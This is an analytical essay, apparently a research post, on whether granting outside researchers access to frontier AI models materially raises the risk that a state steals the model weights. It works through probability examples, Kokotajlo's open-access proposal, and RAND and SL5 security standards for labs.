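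If states could steal weights almost at will, we might expect to have heard of a case by now. The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against a high baseline *b* if thefts are more likely to become public. Let *d* be the chance that a theft becomes public. If thefts are independent, the chance that a lab gets through a year without a *public* theft is 1 − *bd*, and the chance of hearing of none at three labs over three years, or nine lab-years, is (1 − *bd*)⁹.

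| Chance that a theft becomes public | Silence if *b* is 10% a year | Silence if *b* is 90% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 66% |
| 50% | 63% | 0.5% |

This calculation starts by treating the two values of *b* as equally likely. After nine lab-years with no publicly known theft, the probability of the higher value falls to about 41 per cent if only one theft in 20 becomes public, and to below 1 per cent if half do.

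The low figure for *d* seems closer to the truth. Ladish argues that victims never detect most attacks by states, since most of the targets in leaked US National Security Agency records don't appear in public disclosures. A theft of weights would be especially easy to keep secret, because the lab still has its original and a state can run the copy on its own machines without outsiders seeing the results. A lab that discovered the theft might also choose not to announce it.

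There are reasons to put *d* above zero. The F-35 theft became public, as did another of Ladish's examples, China's theft of 22 million personnel records from the American government. A lab that monitors its outgoing traffic might also notice a file as large as the weights. But states may not have tried very hard in past years, when models were less capable and less worth a major operation. The lack of reported thefts is some evidence against thefts that happen every year at every lab, but it is hardly evidence that a state would fail if it made a serious attempt on a lab's best model now.

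### Whether a state that could steal them would try

The baseline risk, *b*, depends on how likely a state is to try to steal the weights during the period and how likely it is to succeed if it tries. The claim that a state could steal the weights is only about the second. If a state has a 20 per cent chance of mounting a serious operation this year, and the operation would succeed 90 per cent of the time, *b* is 18 per cent.

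Ladish concludes that advanced states can compromise almost any target but have to choose carefully which ones are worth the expense. A zero-day can cost millions of dollars to develop, and using one gives defenders a chance to find and fix the flaw. RAND likewise observes that even the leading states rarely mount operations at OC5, its highest level. Ladish still expects the top AI companies to be among the chosen targets, and the value of recent models makes that more likely than when he gave his talk in early 2024.

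Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is an easier way to get some of what the weights offer, because it requires only the ability to query the model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American security agencies warned in September 2026 that six AI firms based in China had run "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If those firms had already had the weights, they would have had less reason to collect answers on that scale. This is weak evidence that nobody had stolen the weights and passed them to the firms, and an intelligence service might still have stolen a model and kept it to itself.

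Distillation also works only on a model the thief can query. A state that wants a model before release can't use the public version as a substitute, so it has a stronger reason to steal the weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic warns that the incentive to steal released models' weights will grow too, as better defences against distillation and stricter checks on customers make theft comparatively more attractive.

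The saturation argument depends more on whether a state could steal the weights than on whether it will try, because a state that never tries won't exploit an added researcher either. Take the state with a 20 per cent chance of trying and a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if it does. Suppose that, when it tries, each of 20 added researchers gives it a 0.1 per cent chance of a way in. Together they raise the risk by 0.04 percentage points, which is the product of a 20 per cent chance of an attempt, a 10 per cent chance that the existing routes fail and a 2 per cent chance that a researcher provides a way in. Putting the overall baseline of 18 per cent and an overall *q* of 0.02 per cent into the basic formula would give 0.33 points, about eight times too much. The rarity of large operations therefore doesn't refute the saturation argument, unless the newcomers themselves make an attempt more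 likely.

A reasonable reading of the evidence is that a top-priority, year-long operation against a lab at or just below SL3 has a 50 to 95 per cent chance of success. The optimists among RAND's experts might go lower and the pessimists higher. It is even harder to know how likely a leading state is to mount such an operation against a particular lab in a given year, and anything from 20 to 95 per cent seems defensible. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high figures gives a baseline risk of roughly 10 to 90 per cent a year. Theft could be nearly certain, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it is.

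For a model that a lab withholds for only three months, the range is lower, at about 3 to 44 per cent if the risk is steady through the year. It may not be, because a state that already has hidden access to the lab's systems could take a new model within days of its completion. A short wait before release would then give little protection.

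## If a state can steal the weights anyway, do extra researchers still add risk?

With a baseline risk somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent a year, the saturation argument is possible but unproven. Even if the true figure is at or above the top of that range, the argument needs more premises to show that outside researchers add almost no risk.

### The argument at its strongest

1. A leading state will very probably steal the weights during the period in question, through routes that already exist.
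2. Any attacker who could reach the weights through an outside researcher would very probably have succeeded without one.
3. Letting researchers in doesn't prompt more attacks, and the lab won't close its existing routes while they have access.
4. The damage depends on whether anyone steals the weights, and hardly at all on when the theft happens or how many thieves succeed.

If all of this is true, the researchers add very little expected damage, whatever the per-person risk *q* is. The marginal risk is (1 − *b*) multiplied by the chance that at least one new person opens a route. That chance can't exceed 100 per cent, so the marginal risk can't exceed 1 − *b*. At a baseline of 95 per cent, the risk rises by at most 5 percentage points, whether the lab admits 20 people or 20,000, and even if one of them is certain to give the state a way in. This limit holds even if academics are careless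 or an unknown number of them are spies.

A five-point increase in the chance of a very large loss is still a large expected loss. For a big or badly vetted group, the bound alone does little to justify access unless *b* is closer to 99 per cent. For a small group, someone defending access can also use an ordinary estimate of *q*. If twenty researchers each carry a 0.1 per cent risk, together they add about 0.1 points at a baseline of 95 per cent, which is a fiftieth of the bound.

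An attacker who could steal the weights by exploiting a researcher would plausibly have succeeded anyway. An intelligence service that can take over a researcher's account and get from there to the weights can probably do the same from an employee's account. The exception is a service that is good at recruiting people but bad at hacking, since the extra researchers may be its best route to the weights.

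The assumption that newcomers don't prompt attacks is weaker. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, one reader suggested that outside groups might refuse to say whether they have special access, because saying so makes them a target for hackers and spies who want their API keys. (An API key identifies a customer whose software sends prompts to a model on the lab's servers.) Other readers thought this was a poor reason for secrecy, since an evaluator has to be able to tell the public what it tested. A stolen key also lets the thief use the model but doesn't give them its weights. But the labs have now publicly named their evaluators, so an attacker who wants to start with an outsider can find out which ones to target.

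### What Kokotajlo expects rivals to learn

The best-developed case for admitting very large numbers of outsiders is forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks a company could well build AGI before 2030 and would then keep it secret for months while using it to automate the company's research. A few dozen people would have to find out whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the White House to hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one is a leak risk, which is the objection at issue here.

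One of his remedies is a commitment to give "at least ten thousand external researchers" API access to every model the company is still using internally. The researchers would use this "heavily monitored" access to look for dangerous behaviour and to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He estimates that this and his other transparency measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem.

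Kokotajlo used to oppose openness of this kind because he thought it would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

In a footnote, Kokotajlo says that the main foreign adversaries will very likely know what is going on "even if they don't have the weights and code". This resembles the saturation argument, but it is about what adversaries will know, and he doesn't say that a state will steal the weights anyway. He recommends a compromise in which scientists can study the latest models and terrorists still can't get the weights.

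Even without extra researchers, a lab's knowledge is more exposed than its weights. Hundreds of people may be able to tell a foreign government, in one sentence, that a lab has automated its own research. The weights are terabytes of data on servers that few people can read. Labs have also deliberately published a good deal of knowledge. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, whose proposals include more disclosure by AI companies, notes that as recently as 2020 OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data. OpenAI did not release the model's weights with those details.

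As an invented example, suppose a state has a 95 per cent chance of learning a lab's main secrets and a 40 per cent chance of stealing its weights. The lab then gives access to 20 extra researchers, each with a 1 per cent chance of leaking the secrets and a 0.1 per cent chance of giving the state a way to steal the weights. The researchers raise the chance that the secrets get out by 0.9 percentage points and the chance that the weights are stolen by 1.2 percentage points. They add less risk to the secrets, even though each researcher is ten times more likely to leak them, because the state would nearly always have learned them anyway.

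The Manhattan Project fits the same pattern. Spies gave the Soviet Union knowledge of how to build a bomb, but it still had to produce the plutonium. A thief who steals a model's weights skips the equivalent step because the expensive training is already done. The analogy has another weakness. A commenter on a forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* says the secrets reached Moscow because some scientists and engineers didn't want any one country to be able to dictate to everyone else. If so, the Soviet Union learned them through people with authorised access. That would make the case good evidence that a determined state learns a great deal, but poor evidence that it would have learned as much no matter how few people the project had let in.

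If 10,000 people each had the illustrative 0.1 per cent chance of opening a route to the weights, it is practically certain that at least one of them would, raising the total risk of theft to nearly 100 per cent whatever the baseline. With a baseline of 50 per cent, each person's risk would have to be at most about one in 500,000 for the group to add no more than 1 percentage point.

That could be realistic for people who can only send prompts to a closely watched interface. Labs already give millions of paying customers this kind of access once they release a model. Some research needs more than prompts, but Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* describes an interface that lets people fine-tune a model and do many other kinds of machine learning research without direct access to it. Kokotajlo's proposal therefore depends more on a very small *q*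 than on a high *b*, and could be sound even at a lab whose weights were hard to steal.

Readers of the forum copy were more worried about misuse, and about rivals training their own models on the model's answers. One of them agreed that a lab could monitor this many researchers well if it gave each a fairly small allowance of text and had people, helped by AI, audit about 0.1 per cent of the transcripts. Such monitoring catches someone who is abusing the model, but it is less effective against an intruder who uses a researcher's login to look for flaws in the interface.

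### Does a fifth more people mean a fifth more risk?

Nardo (2026), in *Third-party model access*, leaves open what the downsides of giving outsiders the same models as insiders would be, and how to reduce them. A commenter on Nardo's earlier post partly answers this in a footnote about fine-tuning interfaces. The commenter writes that opening these interfaces to outsiders might leak some of the lab's intellectual property and allow some misuse. But if far fewer outsiders than employees have access, for example a fifth as many, it seems "totally doable" to the commenter to keep the actual risk from increasing much.

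The footnote's reasoning also applies to theft of the weights, though that isn't its subject. Unlike the saturation argument, it compares the new risk with one the lab already accepts from its own staff. A lab that increased the number of employees with access by a fifth in a year would take on a similar risk, probably with much less debate.

When the chances of theft are small, the risk from people is roughly the number of people multiplied by the risk each one brings. If there are a fifth as many outsiders as employees and they are equally risky, adding them raises the risk from people by about a fifth. If each outsider is five times as risky as an employee, adding them doubles it.

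Suppose 1,000 employees at a lab have access, and each has a 0.01 per cent chance of opening a route to the weights in a year. The lab then gives access to 200 outsiders.

| Chance of theft by routes that don't involve people | Total with employees only | With outsiders as risky as employees | With outsiders five times as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 11.3% | 18.1% |
| 50% | 54.8% | 55.7% | 59.1% |
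| 90% | 91.0% | 91.1% | 91.8% |

The commenter's conclusion holds in every row if the outsiders are as trustworthy as the staff. If they are five times as risky as staff, it holds only where the lab has other serious weaknesses. At a lab where people are the only weakness, the same 200 outsiders add 8.6 percentage points to the risk of theft.

It isn't clear which column is closer to the truth. A lab can vet its employees, issue their laptops and watch how they use them, and it may have much less control over somebody at a university. But an outsider can have much narrower access than an employee, which could put the ratio well below one. The commenter also expects that, over time, labs will rely less on trusting their employees and more on limiting the harm an adversary could do with an employee's access to models and interfaces. That would reduce the risk from both groups.

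METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI, with six people each, are tiny by this standard. Kokotajlo's 10,000 outsiders would equal a fifth of the employees with access only if the lab had 50,000 such employees. If it had 5,000, each outsider could be at most a tenth as risky as an employee for the risk from people to rise by no more than a fifth.

### The state isn't the only thief

The baseline *b* depends on the attacker. Even if a leading state can steal a lab's weights at will, a criminal gang or a less capable government may not be able to, and the saturation argument doesn't apply to those attackers.

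Suppose a leading state has a 90 per cent chance of stealing the weights and a second thief has a 10 per cent chance, independently. Then twenty researchers are given access, and each thief has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting in through each one. The chance that at least one thief succeeds rises only from 91.0 to 91.4 per cent, but the second thief's chance rises from 10 to 11.8 per cent. The second thief accounts for about nine tenths of the rise in the expected number of successful thieves.

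Even if a lab can't keep a model from one government, it can do some good by keeping it from everyone else, if the damage grows with the number of parties who hold the model. A state that steals a powerful model has reason to guard its copy, since it doesn't want terrorists or its rivals to have one either. A gang might sell the weights to several buyers or publish them, and nobody could then get them back.

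A defender of the saturation argument can reply that 0.1 per cent is too high for weaker thieves, because they seldom have the skill to get from a researcher's account to the weights. This is a good reply when researchers only send prompts, but it is less convincing when someone has a copy of the weights.

Another possible reply is that the state's copy may itself leak. If a successful theft by the state had a 30 per cent chance of leading to the second thief getting the weights, that thief would have about a 34 per cent chance of getting them before any researchers were added. The researchers would then add 1.3 percentage points instead of 1.8, which weakens the objection but leaves most of its force.

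Rival companies are a harder case. One reader of the forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* asked whether Kokotajlo's measures would speed up other American companies. The reader didn't expect those companies to spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Another reader replied that people in the industry and its investors probably already know roughly what is going on. That may be true of research directions and results, but it is no reason to think that one American lab could get another's weights.

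### A theft that comes sooner

Even if a theft is bound to happen eventually, giving more people access can bring it forward. Suppose successful thefts occur at random, at an average rate of one a year, so the mean wait for the first is 12 months. If the extra people raise the rate to 1.1 a year, the mean wait falls to 10.9 months. The chance of a theft within ten years is above 99.99 per cent in both cases, so comparing only those chances would miss the change in timing.

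The time lost depends on how often thefts would have happened anyway:

| Expected thefts a year without the newcomers | Mean wait | Mean wait after adding 0.1 a year | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10.9 months | About a month |
| 10 | 36.5 days | 36.1 days | About 9 hours |

The saturation argument can also apply to timing, but only at a much more exposed lab. At one expected theft a year, the chance of at least one theft within the year is 63 per cent. At ten a year, the chance is almost 100 per cent, and the extra researchers bring the first theft forward by less than half a day on average.

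An extra 0.1 a year is also a large addition, equal to 100 researchers who each add 0.1 per cent a year. Twenty such researchers would shorten a 12-month wait by about a week.

A week or a month may not matter much for a model that the lab is about to release, but it could matter a great deal for one that speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the company announces it, so a month is between a ninth and a third of that period. *Model access for third-parties* includes figures from a forecasting model in which the best internal system in February 2029 makes software research 84 times faster, while a system three months older makes it only 9 times faster. Those numbers are very speculative, and a thief would also need enough chips to run the system. But if they are roughly right, getting the newest system a few weeks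 earlier would help a thief more then than it would today.

### A thief has to steal each new model afresh

Labs replace their best models every few months, and a copy of last year's model loses much of its value. The relevant risk is therefore the chance that someone steals each model while it is still valuable. At least one theft may be likely over a year, but the theft of any one model can still be far from certain.

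If a lab produces four models a year, each is its best for three months. At an average rate of one theft a year, a given model has a 22 per cent chance of being stolen while it is new. An extra 0.1 thefts a year raises that to 24 per cent. The expected number of models stolen while new goes from 0.88 to 0.96 a year, or roughly one more every 13 years. The effect is modest, but treating theft as a single event that has probably already happened would leave it out.

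The calculation assumes that the thief starts again with each new model. A state that keeps hidden access to the lab's systems doesn't have to, so its chance of stealing each one would be close to 100 per cent, and the saturation argument would apply to every model.

If a state already has a way to steal the weights, extra researchers add almost no risk until the lab finds the intruder. Finding the intruder lowers the baseline risk of theft for the next model, so the same researchers then add more risk. They also become more useful to the state, because it has just lost its main way in. The saturation argument therefore works best for a lab that never finds its intruders, and no lab would want to base its plans on that.

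The same reasoning makes long periods of secrecy dangerous. In July 2026 Nardo thought it more likely than not that labs would never widely release AI systems that outperform human researchers, or at least not until they had built superintelligence. A thief has four times as long to steal a model that stays new and secret for a year as one that the lab replaces after three months. A longer period of secrecy raises *b*, which supports the saturation argument, but it also makes the weights more valuable to a thief.

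### Many small additions

Each group of researchers may add so little risk that objecting seems pointless, but together the groups add a lot. If a lab has a baseline risk of 50 per cent and admits groups of 20, again at 0.1 per cent per person, the first group adds 1.0 percentage point. Ten groups add a total of 9.1 points, and fifty add 31.6.

Later groups also look safer than earlier ones. The tenth adds 0.8 points and the fiftieth only 0.4, because the lab is already more exposed by then and another group makes less difference. A lab that judged each request separately, by how much it would raise the current risk, would find requests easier to approve as its security got worse.

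In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, one reader thought that if a lab gave one organisation special access, others would ask for the same and complain that a refusal was unfair. Another replied that labs can very easily refuse or ignore such requests. Both may be right, since refusing is easy only if a lab doesn't mind looking inconsistent.

By the saturation argument, the total added risk can't exceed 1 − *b*. At a baseline of 95 per cent, fifty groups add about 3 points between them. At 50 per cent, the bound is too high to be reassuring, so the lab needs its own ceiling on the total. If it allowed outside researchers to add 5 percentage points, it could admit about 105 people at 0.1 per cent each, enough for 17 teams the size of METR's. According to Nardo's post, giving access to three to five organisations might capture most of the benefit, in which case a ceiling might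 sacrifice little. But the post also says the benefit might fall off slowly across its whole list, and then a ceiling would sacrifice much more.

### Does the argument excuse every open hole?

If a state's other routes to the weights make one more route harmless, the same reasoning applies to any hole in a lab's security. Suppose a lab has five independent holes, and each gives a state a 60 per cent chance of success. Together they give it a 99 per cent chance. Fixing any one of them lowers the total by only 1.5 percentage points, so the saturation argument seems to excuse leaving each hole open, and the lab ends up fixing none of them. According to this objection, an argument that leads to that result must be wrong somewhere.

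The arithmetic is correct, but the fixes reduce risk mainly in combination. If the lab closes the five routes one after another, the risk falls by 1.5 points, then 3.8, 9.6, 24 and finally 60. A lab that can close all five should therefore compare closing all of them with closing none. The difference is about 99 points, which strongly favors closing them. The saturation argument is valid only for a lab that will leave its other routes open for as long as the researchers have access.

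Someone can consistently accept this argument for admitting researchers but reject it for leaving a software flaw unfixed. Criminals and hobbyists can exploit many ordinary flaws, so fixing one protects the lab against attackers who would otherwise have little chance of stealing the weights, even if it does nothing to stop a leading state. Keeping out 20 people who can only send prompts offers much less of this protection. Fixing a flaw also takes some engineers' time, while keeping out researchers means losing whatever they would have discovered about the model.

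A defender of wider access can also reply that a lab could let researchers in now and cut their access later, once it has closed enough other routes to the weights for the researchers' access to matter. A lab can cancel an account in a minute, while isolated storage may take years to build. On this view, the lab should let researchers work until then, because keeping them out would add almost no security.

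This works only if the lab would really cut the access. Nardo writes that precedent on model access "might be sticky", and gives that as a reason to push for access soon. Supporters of access hope that what a lab grants today will be hard to withdraw. If they are right, a lab that lets researchers in because its security is poor may still be giving them the same access after its security has improved and the argument for admitting them no longer holds.

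## Why would every added person matter at the highest security levels?

The saturation argument doesn't hold at a lab that has closed off the other ways to steal the weights. A lab can patch its software, disconnect its networks and shield its machines, but people still have to train and run the model. As the technical defences improve, those people account for more of the remaining risk.

Suppose 50 people have access, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving a state's top-priority operation a way to the weights. If the technical routes carry a 60 per cent risk, the total risk is 62 per cent, and adding 20 more people raises it to 62.7 per cent. If the lab then cuts the technical risk to 2 per cent, the total for the original 50 people falls to 6.8 per cent, of which people add 4.8 points. Adding the same 20 people now raises the total to 8.6 per cent, a relative increase of 27 per cent,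 compared with about 1 per cent before. The difference is less dramatic in percentage points, with the 20 people adding 1.8 points instead of 0.8.

It is hard to know whether a lab has reduced its technical risk to 2 per cent. Eight of the 38 attack vectors in RAND's 2024 study are probably out of reach for criminals and industrial spies but feasible for states. RAND also assumes that capable states have methods security experts haven't discovered, and a lab can't deliberately close a route it doesn't know about. If unknown routes raise the technical risk to 10 per cent, the 20 newcomers add 1.7 points, almost as much as before, but the relative rise drops to 12 per cent. The argument sounds strong because of the relative rise, which depends more than the absolute rise on a guess about technical risk.

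### How the rules for people tighten

RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 focuses mostly on reducing what an attacker can target. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Everyone with authorised access to the weights is part of that surface, so RAND wants fewer people to have access. This reduces the risk from traitors, and also from outsiders who impersonate an employee or take over an employee's laptop. Even an honest and careful person therefore adds some risk.

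SL3 also requires several people to authorise sensitive operations, and staff to monitor them by hand. The lab limits how many queries one set of credentials can make. It hires an elite outside team to attack its defences, including by acting as an insider, and keeps two independent layers of security in case one fails.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 controls for reaching SL3, adapted from the United States government's standard catalogue of security measures. The controls are meant to defend against organised criminals and insiders, and they address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed them to be put in place within six to 12 months. If that is realistic, a lab now just below SL3 could have serious defences against its own staff within a year, but it would still have no assurance against a state.

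At SL4, the 2024 benchmark bans devices near the machines that store the weights and calls for a detailed log of everyone who enters. Hardware protection for the monitoring logs makes it harder for an insider to erase evidence.

The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025 that works with security engineers from the frontier labs. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft covering the measures that take years to prepare. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work. They wrote the draft mainly for a lab close to fully automating its own AI research.

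The design by Thiergart and colleagues puts the lab's work on its most dangerous models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, isolated groups of machines called "weight enclaves" hold the weights and run only code the lab has tested and signed. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send requests to a model in an enclave, but hardware limits how fast data can come out. At 1 megabit a second, for example, one terabyte would take about 93 days to leave, and a five-terabyte model would take well over a year. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the limit, which has to suit the size of the model. Transfers too large for it must go on encrypted physical media, so closing the network route makes the people who carry the weights between sites more important.

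All the network's hardware and access points are in "Red Zones", windowless rooms built to a version of the American government's rules for handling secret intelligence. Each staff member has one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, depending on what they can access.

| Sensitivity level | What the person must accept | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement; monitoring | Background disclosure form; periodic criminal checks; new screening every 18 months at SenL-1 |
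| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring than at SenL-2 |
| SenL-4 | Also reporting travel; joint authorisation of critical operations | Also verified interviews with the person and their references |
| SenL-5 | Also special rules for custodians of the weights; restrictions after leaving | Also intensive monitoring; new screening every 13 months |

Anyone without SenL-5, including a SenL-4 employee, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout a visit to a Red Zone, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one of them must hold SenL-5.

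Thiergart and colleagues set no maximum number of people with access. Their rules would still keep the number down, because everyone who uses the network must either pass the highest level of vetting or take up the time of someone who has. The 10,000 outside researchers in Kokotajlo's proposal couldn't log in from their own offices, since the network accepts no external connections. The limits on second jobs would also need some adjustment for embedded evaluators, who are independent because they work for another organisation.

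### How many people fit under a ceiling?

To limit the risk from people, a lab needs to decide how much total risk it will accept. One participant in an online debate defined security as "state-proof" if a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would probably (80 to 90 per cent) fail over two years, and thought this roughly matched SL5. That standard leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance of theft over the two years, or about 5 to 11 per cent a year.

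Suppose the lab allows people with access to account for 5 percentage points of that. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of opening a working route during the two years, about 50 people fit within the allowance. At 0.01 per cent, about 500 do. If the 0.1 per cent chance is per year instead, only about 25 people fit.

Once a lab has used up its risk allowance, it may have to remove an insider's access to admit an outsider. Suppose 50 people with access, each carrying a 0.1 per cent risk, fill the allowance. The lab can admit a team of six equally risky evaluators by taking access away from six employees. If each evaluator is five times as risky, 30 employees have to lose access, and the lab would probably refuse.

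The lab has other options besides that trade. It could keep all 56 people and lower the risk from each by 11 per cent, or it could cut the risk from technical routes by about 0.6 points. It may also find six employees whose access it could remove because they only needed it for an old project. A lab that hasn't checked its access list recently can probably admit a small team without giving up much.

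One benefit of the 50-person allowance is that the lab has to compare an outside evaluator with the least useful of its current access holders. An evaluator who would catch a serious problem in the model might well deserve the place more. Without a ceiling, critics can reject each newcomer for adding risk while nobody questions the risk from existing staff.

Nobody can measure the per-person risk precisely enough to treat 50 or 500 as a real limit. Suppose 500 people had access for two years and the lab somehow knew that none of them had opened a route. At 95 per cent confidence, each person's risk could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, which is 60 times the figure that allowed for 500 people. A clean record at one lab can rule out a very high *q*, but it can't confirm that the lab's allowance is safe.

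The calculation also assumes that the attacker approaches everyone with access. That was doubtful for an intelligence service with time to approach only three people, but it is more reasonable for the operation that SL5 is meant to stop. An attacker with 1,000 experts and $1 billion could assign 20 experts and $20 million to each of 50 access holders, or two experts and $2 million to each of 500. It might still not approach them all, for fear that one would report it.

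### The same rules make each person less dangerous

Many SL5 measures limit what one person can do. A dishonest researcher who can't bring in a phone, run unapproved code or approve a transfer alone is less useful to a state than the same researcher at a lab with ordinary office security. The low-baseline argument usually leaves out this effect, because it keeps *q* fixed while the lab improves everything else.

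The two-person rule could raise the number of people who fit within the 5 points from about 50 to about 355. This assumes that every theft through people needs two independent accomplices and that each access holder has a 0.1 per cent chance of being one.

The benefit shrinks as the group grows, because the number of possible pairs rises much faster than the number of people. A group of 500 has a 9 per cent chance of containing at least two accomplices. Accomplices also seldom act independently. If a single accomplice has a 10 per cent chance of recruiting a colleague or tricking one into giving the second approval, the effective risk per person is 0.01 per cent. At that rate, there is room for about 500 people if this is the only way a theft can happen.

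Vetting is the least certain part of this reply. The disclosure form for SL5 staff imitates the US government's security clearance form, but a private company can check only sources it may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against such a strong attacker, and they raise the possibility of classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. They also don't know how well a lab could monitor staff under privacy laws in California and Illinois, or how to screen people from other countries to the same standard.

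If those problems remain, a lab may cut its technical risk much further than its risk from people. Each added person would then raise the total risk by a larger proportion, as in the low-baseline argument. The gap between the two kinds of risk would be widest for an outside researcher with a long career abroad, because an American lab can find out relatively little about such a person.

Even so, a large relative rise in risk can be small in percentage points. If a lab has a baseline theft risk of 1 per cent and each of six evaluators adds 0.01 percentage points, the evaluators raise the risk by about 6 per cent in relative terms but by only 0.06 points. If their work lowered the chance of an equally damaging accident with the model by 0.1 points, giving them access would reduce the total expected harm.

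The reply doesn't help if each person adds 0.1 per cent, because the same six people then add 0.6 percentage points to the risk. Someone defending their access would have to show that their work justifies that increase. The argument about percentages therefore depends on the size of *q*, which the security level alone doesn't determine.

### Security staff are insiders too

The people who enforce these rules also have access, so Sagan's warning about traitors among nuclear guards applies to them. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* also explains that leaders tend to add guards anyway because, after a disaster, they have to show that they are doing something, even before they understand its causes.

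SL5 would need a large security staff. Keeping two custodians in a Red Zone around the clock takes 336 hours of their time a week. At 40 hours each, that requires nine people, without allowing for illness or holidays. Five such rooms would need 45 custodians, leaving only five places in the allowance of 50 for everyone else, including researchers.

Visitors can increase the number of people who need SenL-5. If six evaluators without SenL-5 work in a Red Zone, and one escort can watch two of them, three escorts have to be free whenever the team is there. If the lab gives three more people SenL-5 for this purpose, and each escort and evaluator adds a 0.1 per cent risk, the escorts add half as much risk as the evaluators. The escorts' risk might be higher, since they can enter alone and help to approve operations on the weights. Vetting the evaluators to SenL-5 would avoid the need for escorts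 but would give six more people the most trusted status in the building.

Avoiding outside software creates a similar problem. An Apollo Research employee, writing in a personal capacity, points out that a lab would have to replace many tools with its own. The engineers it hired to write them could hide flaws in the code, although code review would catch some of these. New internal tools also have fewer users than popular public ones, so accidental flaws are likely to go unnoticed for longer.

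Sagan's warning becomes more important as security improves. Suppose an extra guard would stop one in 20 of the thefts that would otherwise succeed, but has a 0.1 per cent chance of working for the thief. If the risk of theft without the guard is 10 per cent, the guard removes about 0.5 percentage points of risk and adds about 0.1. If the risk is already down to 1 per cent, the guard removes only 0.05 points but still adds about 0.1, so the lab would be safer without the guard. The two effects balance when the initial risk is about 2 per cent.

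These numbers are invented, and a guard on patrol poses much less danger to a file of weights than a custodian does. Still, the example shows that a very secure lab can't assume more security staff will make it safer. The lab should judge outside researchers the same way, by weighing the risk each one adds against the risk they remove. Like a good guard, an evaluator who finds a weakness in the lab's defences may remove more risk than they add.

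### What strict security costs research

The same Apollo Research employee makes the low-baseline argument in strong terms, claiming that a lab can't give wide access to its latest models without *massively* increasing the security risk. "Wide" covers the range of experiments as well as the number of people and AI systems involved. The employee doesn't estimate the increase. At a lab with a very low baseline, "massively" could accurately describe the relative increase, but the absolute increase could be anything from a fraction of a percentage point to most of the lab's risk allowance.

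The author concedes that strict security would greatly slow research, and may hurt safety research more than work on making models stronger. There are few general theories of how advanced AI systems behave, so safety researchers learn mainly by testing the best model available. They need wide access to train it in different ways, see how it responds, and look for gaps in the systems meant to control it.

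Much of the delay would come from waiting for approval of experiments and tools, and a false alarm could lock researchers out of their own workspace. They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see fewer results from other teams. If the lab didn't yet trust its newest model, they also couldn't use it freely in their work, which would become a serious handicap once models do research as well as people. The author still thinks a company developing something capable of extreme harm should accept these delays and restrictions.

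Some of the drawbacks are already visible in the SL5 draft. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, needs direct access to the weights, so it has to take place in an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding there and require the lab to test and sign all code before it runs. Interpretability researchers often change their next experiment as soon as they see a result. Under these rules, each change might have to wait for approval, so even a researcher the lab trusts completely would get less done.

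RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* predicts similar trade-offs in protecting the knowledge behind a model. Protecting it from highly capable states could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Those limits would be especially hard on outside researchers, who normally expect to return to their own institutions and discuss their findings.

If everyone inside works more slowly and every new person needs vetting and supervision, the twentieth outsider may contribute much less than they would on an open network. That is one reason for strict limits, but these burdens also make the remaining places more valuable. A lab that gave most of them to people making the model stronger, and kept out those who check it, would reduce the risk of theft only slightly and lose the research most likely to reveal a problem.

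### Can any lab reach that level?

No lab yet has the level of security that the low-baseline argument assumes. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones starting on parts of SL4. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A lab could prepare for that without ever making the switch.

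A second participant in the debate over state-proof security flatly rejected the idea that a lab could achieve 80 per cent protection over two years against one of a state's highest priorities. The first participant replied that they meant RAND's OC5, a narrower class of operation. The critic still thought it unreasonable to expect a lab to protect a file in constant use for that long. They also predicted, from experience in formal security work, that labs would refuse the isolation and supplier rules, adopt something much weaker, and call it equivalent.

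The second objection seems more damaging than the first. Engineers can work on a technical problem, but a rule that makes everyday work miserable encourages exceptions, and each exception can become a way to steal the weights. A lab that relies on the low-baseline argument could then wrongly treat its outside researchers as the main remaining danger while its own staff bypass the controls meant to restrict employees.

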